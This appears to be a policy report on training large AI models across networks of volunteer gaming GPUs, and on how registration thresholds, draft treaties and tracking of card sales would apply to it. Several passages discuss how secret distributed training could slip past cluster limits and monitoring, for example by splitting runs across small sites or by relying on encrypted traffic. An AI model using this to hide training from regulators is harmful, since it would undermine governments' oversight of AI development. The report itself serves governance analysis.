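The number α sets how far the model moves. When it is 1, the new model is simply the average of the participants' models.

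Douillard and colleagues found that participants could train for up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the participants' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that if this pattern continued, a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data center to get the same result.

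Participants can also shrink the updates they send. In the 72.7-billion-parameter run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 30 batches, and its software then divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers. The software kept the 64 largest numbers in each block and rounded each of them to 2 bits. Another 12 bits recorded each number's position in the block. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits to send, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed for all 4,096 numbers at ordinary 32-bit precision.

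The software saved the parts of each update it didn't send, reduced them by 5%, and added them to the next update, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually grow large enough to send.

Compression cut each participant's update from about 290 GB to 2 GB. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time training. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes, and the GPUs spent about 82% of their time training.

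It's less clear whether a home connection would have been fast enough for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues give the speed limits as 110 "Mb/s" for uploads and 500 "Mb/s" for downloads. If they mean megabits, uploading one update would take about 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. Megabytes would fit the reported time much better, but the connections would then be eight times as fast, well beyond what most homes have.

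### Fitting a large model on small cards

DiLoCo does not reduce the memory each participant needs, because each one must hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, even an RTX 5090 can train only about 2 billion parameters. By the same measure, each Covenant-72B participant needed about 1,160 GB, which would take 37 RTX 5090s to hold, not counting the data passing through the model.

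*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which volunteers with consumer hardware trained a small model in 22 days. The same training would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight V100s, an older data center GPU. Every volunteer held a full copy of the model.

Volunteers can train larger models by dividing the layers among themselves, as the Tsinghua team did among the cards in its servers. SWARM, a 2023 method, adapted this idea to computers that are slow, differ in capability and may drop out. The startup Pluralis Research used a similar system to train Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

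Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held one stage. A coordinator, which was a computer that needed no GPU, sent a piece of text to a machine in the first stage. It then passed the result to a machine in the second stage, and so on through the seventh, which measured the error. The corrections went back through the same machines in reverse order. With 745 coordinators running at once, every stage usually had work.

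A middle stage had about 900 million parameters, few enough to fit on a 24 GB card. Pluralis freed more GPU memory by keeping the master copy of the parameters and the running averages used to update them in the computer's ordinary memory.

Dividing a model this way creates two kinds of traffic. The first is the results that each stage sends to the next. These would have come to 671 megabits for each piece of text, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, while a typical machine finished its calculations in less than 0.3 seconds. Pluralis therefore restricted the form of each layer's output so that a list of numbers one-hundredth as long describes it exactly. The second is between machines that hold the same stage, because their copies drift apart as in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps, these machines averaged a different 5% of their parameters, so averaging all of them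 took 400 steps.

Slow connections between machines matter less as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that crosses between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Avraham and colleagues conclude that their method should become easier to use with larger models.

Small cards reduce this advantage. One layer of Covenant-72B has roughly 0.9 billion parameters, so a 24 GB card would have room for only one. One copy of the model would need about 80 machines instead of seven, and every piece of text would have to cross the internet at each step, in both directions. More coordinators could hide the delay by keeping more text in progress, but the system that machines use to find one another slows down disproportionately as coordinators join.

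Training Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient as training a similar model on a cluster of H100s, measured as text processed per unit of theoretical computing power. Its machines ran at 24% of their theoretical speed on average, and at about 20% in the middle stages, the only ones open to outsiders. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Network delay seems to have mattered more, because contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% less text than those with the shortest. The contributors with the longest delays also tended to have gaming cards, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

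The method kept working despite constant turnover among the machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once, the model recovered within a few thousand steps. Its training error stayed close to, but slightly above, that of a comparison run in a data center.

### The main runs

The table covers the main runs through December 2026. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the common approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token.

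| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 approved nodes | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research, on its Psyche network) | 2025 | 40 billion | about 2.9 × 10²³ | approved only | GPU type unclear |
| Node0 (Pluralis) | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | open to volunteers | GPU type unclear |
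| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect), reinforcement learning only | 2025 | 32 billion | – | more than 800 nodes | GPU type unclear |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72.7 billion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | average of 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 outside machines at a time, 330 in all | gaming, workstation and L40S cards |

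Covenant-72B appears to be the largest volunteer run so far. Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-3, was a larger reinforcement learning run, but it doesn't count because the company ran it in a centralized setting.

A cryptocurrency network called Bittensor coordinated the training of Covenant-72B and rewarded participants for useful updates. Participants needed no approval, but Covenant AI expected each of them to bring at least eight B200 GPUs, so someone with a gaming PC could not have taken part. With 17 participants at a time, that made about 135 B200s, which equal roughly 1,800 RTX 4090s in 16-bit training speed.

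The amount of computation used to train these models is also a poor guide to their quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, slightly above the 65.6% that Lidin and colleagues measured for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Consilience used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B but scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

### How much of Pluralis-8B ran on gaming cards?

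Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 outside machines as "predominantly consumer GPUs", counting workstation cards as consumer GPUs. RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s were in 55% of the machines, workstation cards (the RTX 6000 Ada or RTX PRO 6000) were in 23%, and the L40S, a data center card, was in 22%.

These percentages count every machine that ever joined, and the gaming cards' share fell during the run. RTX 4090s dropped from about 32% of the outside machines in late May to 9% in late June, while RTX 5090s rose from 17% to 31%. By the end, gaming cards made up about 40% of the outside machines, and the L40S was the most common model. Pluralis had barred more powerful data center GPUs to show that its system could work without them. If it had admitted H100s, the gaming cards would probably have contributed a smaller share.

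Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own. It ran the first and last stages entirely on these and kept four in each of the five middle stages. The published speeds for the first and last stages work out to 504 trillion operations per second per machine, which is the speed listed for an RTX PRO 6000. If the company's other machines were as fast, it supplied a little over half of the network's theoretical computing power.

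In late May, gaming cards supplied only about 13% of the network's 16-bit training speed. The network had about 19 RTX 4090s and 10 RTX 5090s, which together could perform about 5,300 trillion operations per second, out of a network total of 39,749 trillion.

Even the machines with gaming cards may not have been gaming PCs. Pluralis required 80 GB of system RAM, more than most gaming PCs have, and the median machine had 504 GB. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. These figures are more like those of servers, perhaps rented by the hour, than those of home computers. Pluralis didn't publish who owned the machines.

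The joining procedure also favored machines that stayed on all the time. A new machine's copy of its stage was usually out of date, so the machine had to spend 400 steps catching up and another 100 warming up before its work counted. At about 50 seconds a step, that took nearly seven hours. A machine that left and rejoined normally had to repeat this, so someone who lent a card only overnight would have contributed almost nothing.

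Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to take part, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them. It rejected most requests because the run had room for only about 60 outside machines at a time. This method always has some limit because copies of a stage drift further apart when more machines hold them. Pluralis could therefore have expanded the network somewhat, but it couldn't simply have put a hundred times as many machines on each stage.

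### How many gaming cards would a larger run take?

A card-year is the work one card does in a year of continuous running. If an RTX 4090 achieves 30% of its 16-bit training speed, it does:

165.2 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a year

The assumption of 30% is a little generous, since the middle stages of Pluralis-8B managed about 20%. The table gives both.

| Size of run | RTX 4090 card-years at 30% | At 20% |
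|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 20 | 30 |
| Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 310 | 460 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 640 | 960 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 64,000 | 96,000 |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 320,000 | 480,000 |

Using RTX 5090s would cut these numbers by about a fifth. None of the figures includes the extra computation needed when many copies of a model train separately and diverge.

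A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used for Covenant-72B, looks feasible for a large group of enthusiasts. They could finish in 100 days with about 2,300 RTX 4090s, or 3,500 at the lower speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which some laws begin to impose duties on developers, would need 23,000 to 35,000 cards for the same 100 days. No one has trained a single large model on even a thousand scattered gaming cards. Folding@home's peak of about 280,000 GPUs shows that volunteers could supply enough cards in principle, but that project could send each volunteer a separate piece of work.

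### How large could volunteer runs become?

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized training runs in 2025 used about 600,000 times as much computation as those in 2020, growing about 20-fold a year. Frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks engineers can solve the problem of slow links, but doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough computers. It considers two precedents for how large a network might get:

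- Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a network could do a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's.
- Bitcoin's network of specialized computers represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center with about a gigawatt of power, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Folding@home estimate may be too low for a network of modern gaming cards. If 280,000 volunteers each had an RTX 4090 running at 30% of its peak speed, they could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, six times Epoch AI's figure. This calculation is optimistic, though, because most volunteers own cheaper cards with less memory and don't run them around the clock.

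Bitcoin is a weaker precedent for gaming cards. Its miners expect a profit, so they invest in specialized chips and large sites with their own power supply. An AI network that grew the same way would probably resemble Covenant-72B's, with paid participants running servers. It might be hard to govern, but for reasons that have little to do with gaming cards.

Growth may also have slowed since Epoch AI published its estimate in December 2025. The largest decentralized runs had by then used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within the earlier range, and Pluralis-8B is below it. A year is a short time to judge a trend, though, and a larger project may already be under way.

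The leading companies are far ahead of volunteer networks. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known size, at about a thousand times the computation of Covenant-72B, and companies have released stronger models since. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. Matching that would take about three million RTX 4090s, more than ten times the number of GPUs in Folding@home at its peak. Lee expected the largest site to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026.

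However, a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier, and developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI expects decentralized models to trail the frontier by less than their computing power suggests, partly because of this falling need for computation.

### Jobs that suit small cards better

Pretraining makes the heaviest demands on memory and on links between computers. Volunteers with gaming cards can contribute more easily to later stages, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the kinds that scored well.

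The computers that generate the attempts only run the model, so they need memory for its parameters but not for the rest of the 16 bytes per parameter that training requires. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 16 GB and fits on an RTX 4090. Training the same model in the ordinary way takes about 512 GB.

Communication is also simpler because these computers don't have to exchange anything with one another. Each one downloads the latest version of the model and sends back text, which takes up little space. Downloading 16 GB at 200 megabits per second takes about 11 minutes, but a computer can keep working with the old version while it waits. Epoch AI notes that developers often use attempts from a model two to five updates out of date.

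Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. It threw out groups of attempts that had all scored the same, since the model can't learn from them, so the nodes had to generate more. Generating attempts took four times as much computing power as training, or about 80% of the total. The training itself still required computers that could hold the full training state.

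Fine-tuning suits volunteer networks mainly because it requires so little computation. After pretraining Covenant-72B, the developers taught it to follow instructions using 14.8 billion tokens of text, without the volunteers. By the usual approximation, that took about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or four RTX 4090 card-years, compared with 310 for pretraining. Groups that train only a small set of added parameters, a method that already works on single gaming cards, also have much less data to exchange.

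Volunteer networks can also run large models, though slowly. In BigScience's *Petals*, each volunteer loads part of a model and connects to others who hold the rest. This lets people with ordinary cards use models of up to 405 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model produces only up to six tokens per second, because every token has to pass through a chain of computers. A converted 48 GB RTX 4090 could produce several times as many by itself.

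Volunteers who fine-tune a model or improve it with reinforcement learning usually start with one that a company has pretrained and released, such as QwQ-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They may add very little computation compared with what the company used, so the size of their own training run is a poor measure of the resulting model's capability.

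## Would registering clusters or training runs reach networks of gaming cards?

Governments can try to oversee volunteer training without registering anyone's graphics card, by putting a duty on whoever organizes a large training run or operates a large group of connected chips. The European Union and California already regulate training runs, whatever hardware they use, but no volunteer run has come close to the sizes at which the heavier duties begin. The United States briefly had a reporting rule for clusters, and researchers have since proposed a much stricter one. The proposed rule would cover volunteer networks, as well as some gaming cafés and university labs, but the authorities would struggle to enforce it against a volunteer network that tried to hide.

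### Duties tied to the training run

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model belongs in this class or foreseeably will.

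California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It applies to any person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above that threshold, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. A volunteer network would have lighter duties, mainly to publish a transparency report when it releases a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

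Neither law depends on the type of chip, so neither needs extending to cover gaming cards. But Covenant-72B, the largest volunteer run so far, used about a twentieth of the computation set as the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. Covenant-72B is above that figure and Pluralis-8B is below it. Developers who release a model under an open license can be exempt from some of these duties.

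The United States had a similar rule from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). About 230 RTX 4090s could do 10²³ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, so a club of gaming card owners could have reached the biological threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 230,000 cards.

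Whose computation counts is less obvious when volunteers build on a company's model. Under SB 53, the total for a model includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. But a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using, or intending to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. Volunteers who add only a little training probably don't qualify, however capable the resulting model is.

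California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Who answers for a volunteer run?

A duty on the developer works only if someone counts as the developer. When a consortium builds a model, the responsible party in the EU is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. BCLP also lists a person who uploads a model to an online repository as an example of a responsible provider. That might give regulators someone to contact even if a network had no formal organization.

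So far, regulators could easily reach these networks through the companies behind them. Pluralis, Covenant AI and Prime Intellect each started the training run they are known for. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million in venture funding across six startups in this field by 2025, so a regulator could begin by contacting a handful of companies. They also found that no training network was yet fully decentralized. If one becomes so, there may be no company for regulators to hold responsible.

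SB 53 would probably not apply to a gamer who lends a card to a network, because that person would have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is sensible, since the gamer may have no say in what the network trains.

Ansari's main criticism of such laws is that they rely on developers to report their own computation. Neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available evidence, but they don't cover privately owned computers, where most gaming cards are. But outsiders can check an open volunteer run more easily than a company's private one. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and the amount of training text can estimate the total computation, and Covenant AI published both.

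### How many gaming cards make a cluster?

According to Ansari, the 2023 US order also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. (Rahman gives the link speed as 300 gigabits, for the order and BIS's draft rule together.) It would take about 150,000 RTX 4090s to reach 10²⁰ at their peak 8-bit speed, or about 600,000 at their usual 16-bit training speed, so only someone building an enormous facility would have had to report gaming cards. A volunteer network of any size would have been exempt because its links are too slow. Pluralis required 200 megabits per second, a five-hundredth of the 100-gigabit threshold.

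*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a much lower limit. Like Rahman, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Governments would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

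The draft measures a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the TPP of 16 H100s at 253,440. The table shows how many cards of each kind would exceed that limit and, if all types of memory counted, how many would exceed a second limit of 1,280 GB of memory, which Rahman proposed in 2026.

| Card | Cards to exceed the computing limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
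|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB | 48 | 27 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 32 | 14 |
| RTX PRO 5500 (workstation) | at least 53 | 16 |

A home PC with one RTX 5090 has a TPP of 0.42 H100-equivalents, far below the limit of 16. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly for this reason, noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own so many. Gaming cards reach the limit for less money. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would have cost $76,000 at the January 2026 price of $2,000 each, and would cost about $266,000 at the October price of $7,000.

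TPP also overstates how fast gaming cards can train models. At 30% of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to do 10²² FLOP, while 47 RTX 4090s, the most an owner could keep unregistered, would take about 50 days. Both would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the treaty used 16-bit training speed instead of TPP, the limit would be 96 RTX 4090s.

### Cafés, labs and shops

The draft treaty covers chips in the same place, whether or not they work together. Its definition of a cluster includes "any set of AI chips" above the limit, and it counts hardware that people can repurpose for AI. A gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s would therefore be a covered cluster even if its customers only played games. If officials read the definition literally, so would a shop with 48 of them boxed in a stockroom.

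A university lab is a more reasonable target. The Tsinghua team that trained a small model on gaming cards first used 24 RTX 5090s, which would have been under the limit. When it moved to 96 cards, or about 41 H100-equivalents, it would have had to register.

For each registered cluster, governments would list the location, the number and type of chips, and serial numbers where available. They would update the list at least every 90 days, and inspectors could visit. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely. This would be workable for a university but not for a gaming café, whose customers need the machines in front of them. The treaty lets inspectors treat facilities differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI, so the coalition could be more lenient with a café. An explicit exemption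 for cards used for games would be clearer, though someone would have to check how owners used them.

Finding all these places would be slow. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, but to need until the second year for those between 16 and 100. Their timetable lists "Never" for a lone H100-equivalent. Satellites and electricity records don't help find clusters in the 16 to 100 range. Forty-eight RTX 4090s draw about 22 kilowatts, which doesn't stand out in a city. The authorities would have to rely on owners reporting themselves, payments for chips that people hand in, undercover purchases and monitoring of the black market.

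### "Networked to perform workloads together"

Chips can count as a cluster under the treaty if they are in the same building, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last clause has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so it covers a volunteer network if the network's chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

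Pluralis-8B would have qualified, because its machines together had the 16-bit training speed of about 40 H100s in late May 2026, though many of them held just one gaming card. The clause matters less for Covenant-72B, whose participants each brought at least eight B200s. That equals about 18 H100s, so each participant would have needed to register even if it had not joined the network.

The draft treaty would in effect ban a run like Pluralis-8B. The run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the prohibited level but high enough that American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the facility and approve the training in writing. A volunteer network has no facility to inspect, and gathering its machines in one would defeat its purpose.

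The clause also doesn't require the shared work to be AI, so Folding@home would seem to be a covered cluster too. Because machines keep joining and leaving a network, someone who lends one card can't easily know whether the network is over the limit on a given day. A workable rule would put the duty on whoever coordinates the network, not on the people who lend cards.

A ban on secret training over a network is harder to enforce than to draft. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty already prohibited such training, but that the authorities might not be able to prove it had happened. Having a few chips in an office is legal, so an inspector who finds them must also establish what they were computing and which other machines they were working with. The owner can deny taking part. Because most internet traffic is encrypted, an outside observer can see how much data a machine exchanges and with whom,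 but not what the data contains.

An open volunteer network is much easier to investigate than a secret one. It has to advertise for members, so an official could read the announcement or join. Its coordinator also sees the internet addresses of the machines that connect, which don't name the owners but could help identify them. A small group that owns all its machines and tells nobody is the most likely to stay hidden.

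### A limit on memory

Rahman concluded that a determined developer could spread a large training run over many small sites, each below every registration limit proposed so far. Rahman extrapolated this from much smaller experiments. The modeled sites use data center chips, so the conclusion is evidence of a gap in the rules more than of any special danger from gaming cards.

The proposed remedy is to register clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their computing power is below the limit. A cap on a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Developers could still split a model across sites, but that wastes computation. Rahman estimates that the change would make a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly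 double.

The texts differ on whether this limit applies to gaming cards. Data center GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Gaming and workstation cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. Rahman defines the limit as 1,280 GB of HBM and says that rendering farms with GDDR cards fall well below it. MIRI's explanation also mentions high-bandwidth memory, but the amended definition in the treaty uses the term "accelerator memory", which would include GDDR. Rahman's paper also says at one point that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which conflicts with the proposed 1,280 GB limit.

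Whether GDDR counts toward the memory limit doesn't matter for ordinary gaming cards. They have slightly less memory per unit of TPP than an H100, so a growing cluster reaches the computing limit first. A rendering farm with 50 RTX 4090s would have to register under the computing limit regardless of the memory rule. Counting GDDR does matter for converted cards and workstation cards. If it counts, 14 RTX PRO 6000s form a covered cluster, compared with 32 if it doesn't. A small animation studio could own 14, but so could a company that wants to train models quietly. Rahman's reasoning about memory applies to that company's cards too, so excluding GDDR would recreate part of the gap the limit is meant to close.

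### Which countermeasures are worth the trouble?

Rahman rated six possible measures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone who isn't training AI in secret.

| Measure | Burden on others | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | very low | high | low |
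| Registry of chips that can prove their location | low | high | medium |
| Inspections at short notice | low | medium | medium |
| Registration above 1,280 GB of memory | low | medium | medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | medium | very low | very low |
| Caps on internet speed | extreme | high | low |

Rahman recommends everything in the table except traffic monitoring and speed caps. These are one researcher's judgments rather than measurements, but they are plausible. Speed caps would obstruct a training network, but they would also slow the internet for every household in the country. Traffic monitoring would intrude on people's privacy and still miss most unauthorized training. Whistleblower programs cost little and work better as an operation grows, because every site needs people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. According to Rahman, the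 US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report chip export violations, and a similar program could cover unauthorized training.

A chip registry would impose little burden if it covered only specialized AI chips. Including every gaming card would make it a far larger undertaking.

### How serious is the gap?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told Transformer that fears that governments can't manage decentralized training are overstated (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*). Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and a government can keep track of what they buy. In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said it is almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

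Volunteers have since trained much larger models than the 10-billion-parameter one the article mentions. Those models still used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, so Heim and Pilz are still right about the frontier. Their argument is less reassuring about models well below it, such as those around the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Transformer* also warned that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips and could make training harder to monitor, and Prime Intellect has shown that volunteers can do this kind of training.

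Kryś and colleagues take a middle position. They expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that volunteers invent. They worry more about what happens after a model is finished, since there may be no way to shut down a network that runs it without a central operator. But they also see benefits, because people could train models on private data without handing it over, and a few companies would have less control over the technology. They write that governments may not need to intervene if volunteer models stay well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defenses. They ask for a precise estimate of how much computing power the world's consumer GPUs could supply, which would help show how much these risks and benefits matter.

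Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, is more critical of thresholds in general. It argues that a published size limit lets people work out exactly how to stay below it. It adds that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper, but if regulators raise it, they miss small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. The essay still considers training on the scale of Folding@home unlikely.

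Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep catching equally capable models, a government would have to lower its cluster limit at the same rate. A limit of 48 RTX 4090s would fall to 16 after one year, about 5 after two, and a single card after three and a half. Although Scher and colleagues advocate a worldwide halt, they don't want to lower the limit that far. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead restrict research on more efficient training and on decentralized methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

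## Can the sale, ownership and location of gaming cards be tracked?

A government could record most first sales of the fastest gaming cards, because only a few million exist and nearly all new ones pass through known companies. Tracking the cards after that would be much harder. A shop can't control what a buyer does with a card, an owner who sells one second-hand has little reason to report it, and Nvidia didn't design the cards now in use for location verification.

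### How many cards there are

Peddie (2026) estimates in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* that about 44.8 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2025. About 35.5 million more shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Shipments usually rise in the third quarter, by an average of 13.6% over ten years, but in 2026 they fell by 9.9%. In *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, Peddie (2026) attributes the drop to AI companies' demand for memory, which has made cards more expensive, and to early purchases by people who expected prices to rise. Peddie forecasts shipments of only 33.6 million in 2028.

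These figures count shipments to card makers, not sales to customers, as PC Gamer noted in *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026). Peddie's firm also revises them. For the last quarter of 2025, it raised its count for AMD, Nvidia's main rival, from about 600,000 to a million. The difference of 400,000 cards hardly changes the total, but it may be close to a year's sales of the RTX 5090.

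Estimates of the installed base, meaning all the cards in use, are even less certain. Jon Peddie Research's *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast 152 million cards for 2029. A few months later, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) raised that forecast to 183 million, while predicting a faster decline in sales. A register of every desktop graphics card in the world would therefore need between 150 and 200 million entries.

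The control limit covers far fewer cards. Of Nvidia's gaming cards, only the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and Peddie's public summaries don't give sales by model. The best public clue is the monthly survey of players' computers by Valve, the company that runs the game store Steam. In 2025 the survey found an RTX 4090 in roughly 1% of participating computers, and by the end of the year an RTX 5090 in roughly 0.3%. Valve last gave a figure for monthly users, 132 million, for 2021. Multiplying the two gives:

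RTX 4090: 1% × 132 million ≈ 1.3 million

RTX 5090: 0.3% × 132 million ≈ 0.4 million

Steam's record for simultaneous users has risen by about half since 2021. If monthly users rose as much, the estimates become 2 million and 0.6 million. The survey is voluntary and misses cards that never run games, such as those in Chinese workshops. It was also taken too early to count the RTX 5090s sold in 2026. Allowing for all this, there are probably between two and four million of these cards worldwide.

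Nvidia's gaming revenue, which PC Gamer puts at $3.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, allows a rough check on estimates of RTX 5090 sales. If buyers took 0.4 to 0.6 million of the cards that year, an average quarter's sales would have been worth $200 million to $300 million at the list price of about $2,000. That is 5% to 8% of the quarter's gaming revenue, which is believable for an expensive card that few people buy, while an estimate of five million cards a year is not believable. At 0.4 to 0.6 million cards, the RTX 5090 made up about 1% of the desktop cards shipped in 2025.

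### How the covered number grows

That 1% will rise if BIS keeps the limit at 4,800. The table shows how many more generations the successors of today's cheaper cards would take to reach the limit. It uses the latest rates of improvement per generation, which are 15% for the RTX 5080 and 27% for the RTX 5090.

| Card | TPP | Generations at 15% | Generations at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 3 (barely short after 2) | 2 |
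| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 4 | 3 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 7 | 4 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 9 | 5 |

Nvidia has recently released a new generation every two years or a little longer. At the faster rate, a successor to the RTX 5070, a popular mid-priced card, would reach the limit in eight to ten years. By then, a register designed for a small group of wealthy enthusiasts would include a large share of gaming PC buyers. If buyers outside China disliked the paperwork enough, Nvidia could also keep cards just below the limit everywhere, as it already does in China.

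The largest holdings of data center GPUs belong to the dozen or so companies that Heim and Pilz counted, although nobody publishes a count of all the organizations that own them. Nvidia reported that two direct customers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, although some direct customers build servers for others. An official could phone all of the largest owners within a week, but RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s have millions of owners, almost all of whom have one card.

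### Photo ID at Micro Center

At least one American store has begun to check who buys these cards. In the autumn of 2026, a Reddit user bought a prebuilt PC with an RTX 5090 from a Micro Center in Tustin, California. The manager scanned the buyer's driver's license and required a signed form, titled "advanced computing product purchaser declaration" according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*.

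Buyers give their name, address, phone number and email address, and state where they will install the card and what they will use it for, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026). They must also name anyone else who will use the card. They then promise that it will stay in the United States.

The evidence for a chain-wide policy is limited to one photographed form and comments from other customers. Some of them described similar checks at other stores, on other cards and as early as 2025. Micro Center had not answered questions from Tom's Hardware when the Brazilian outlet published its account.

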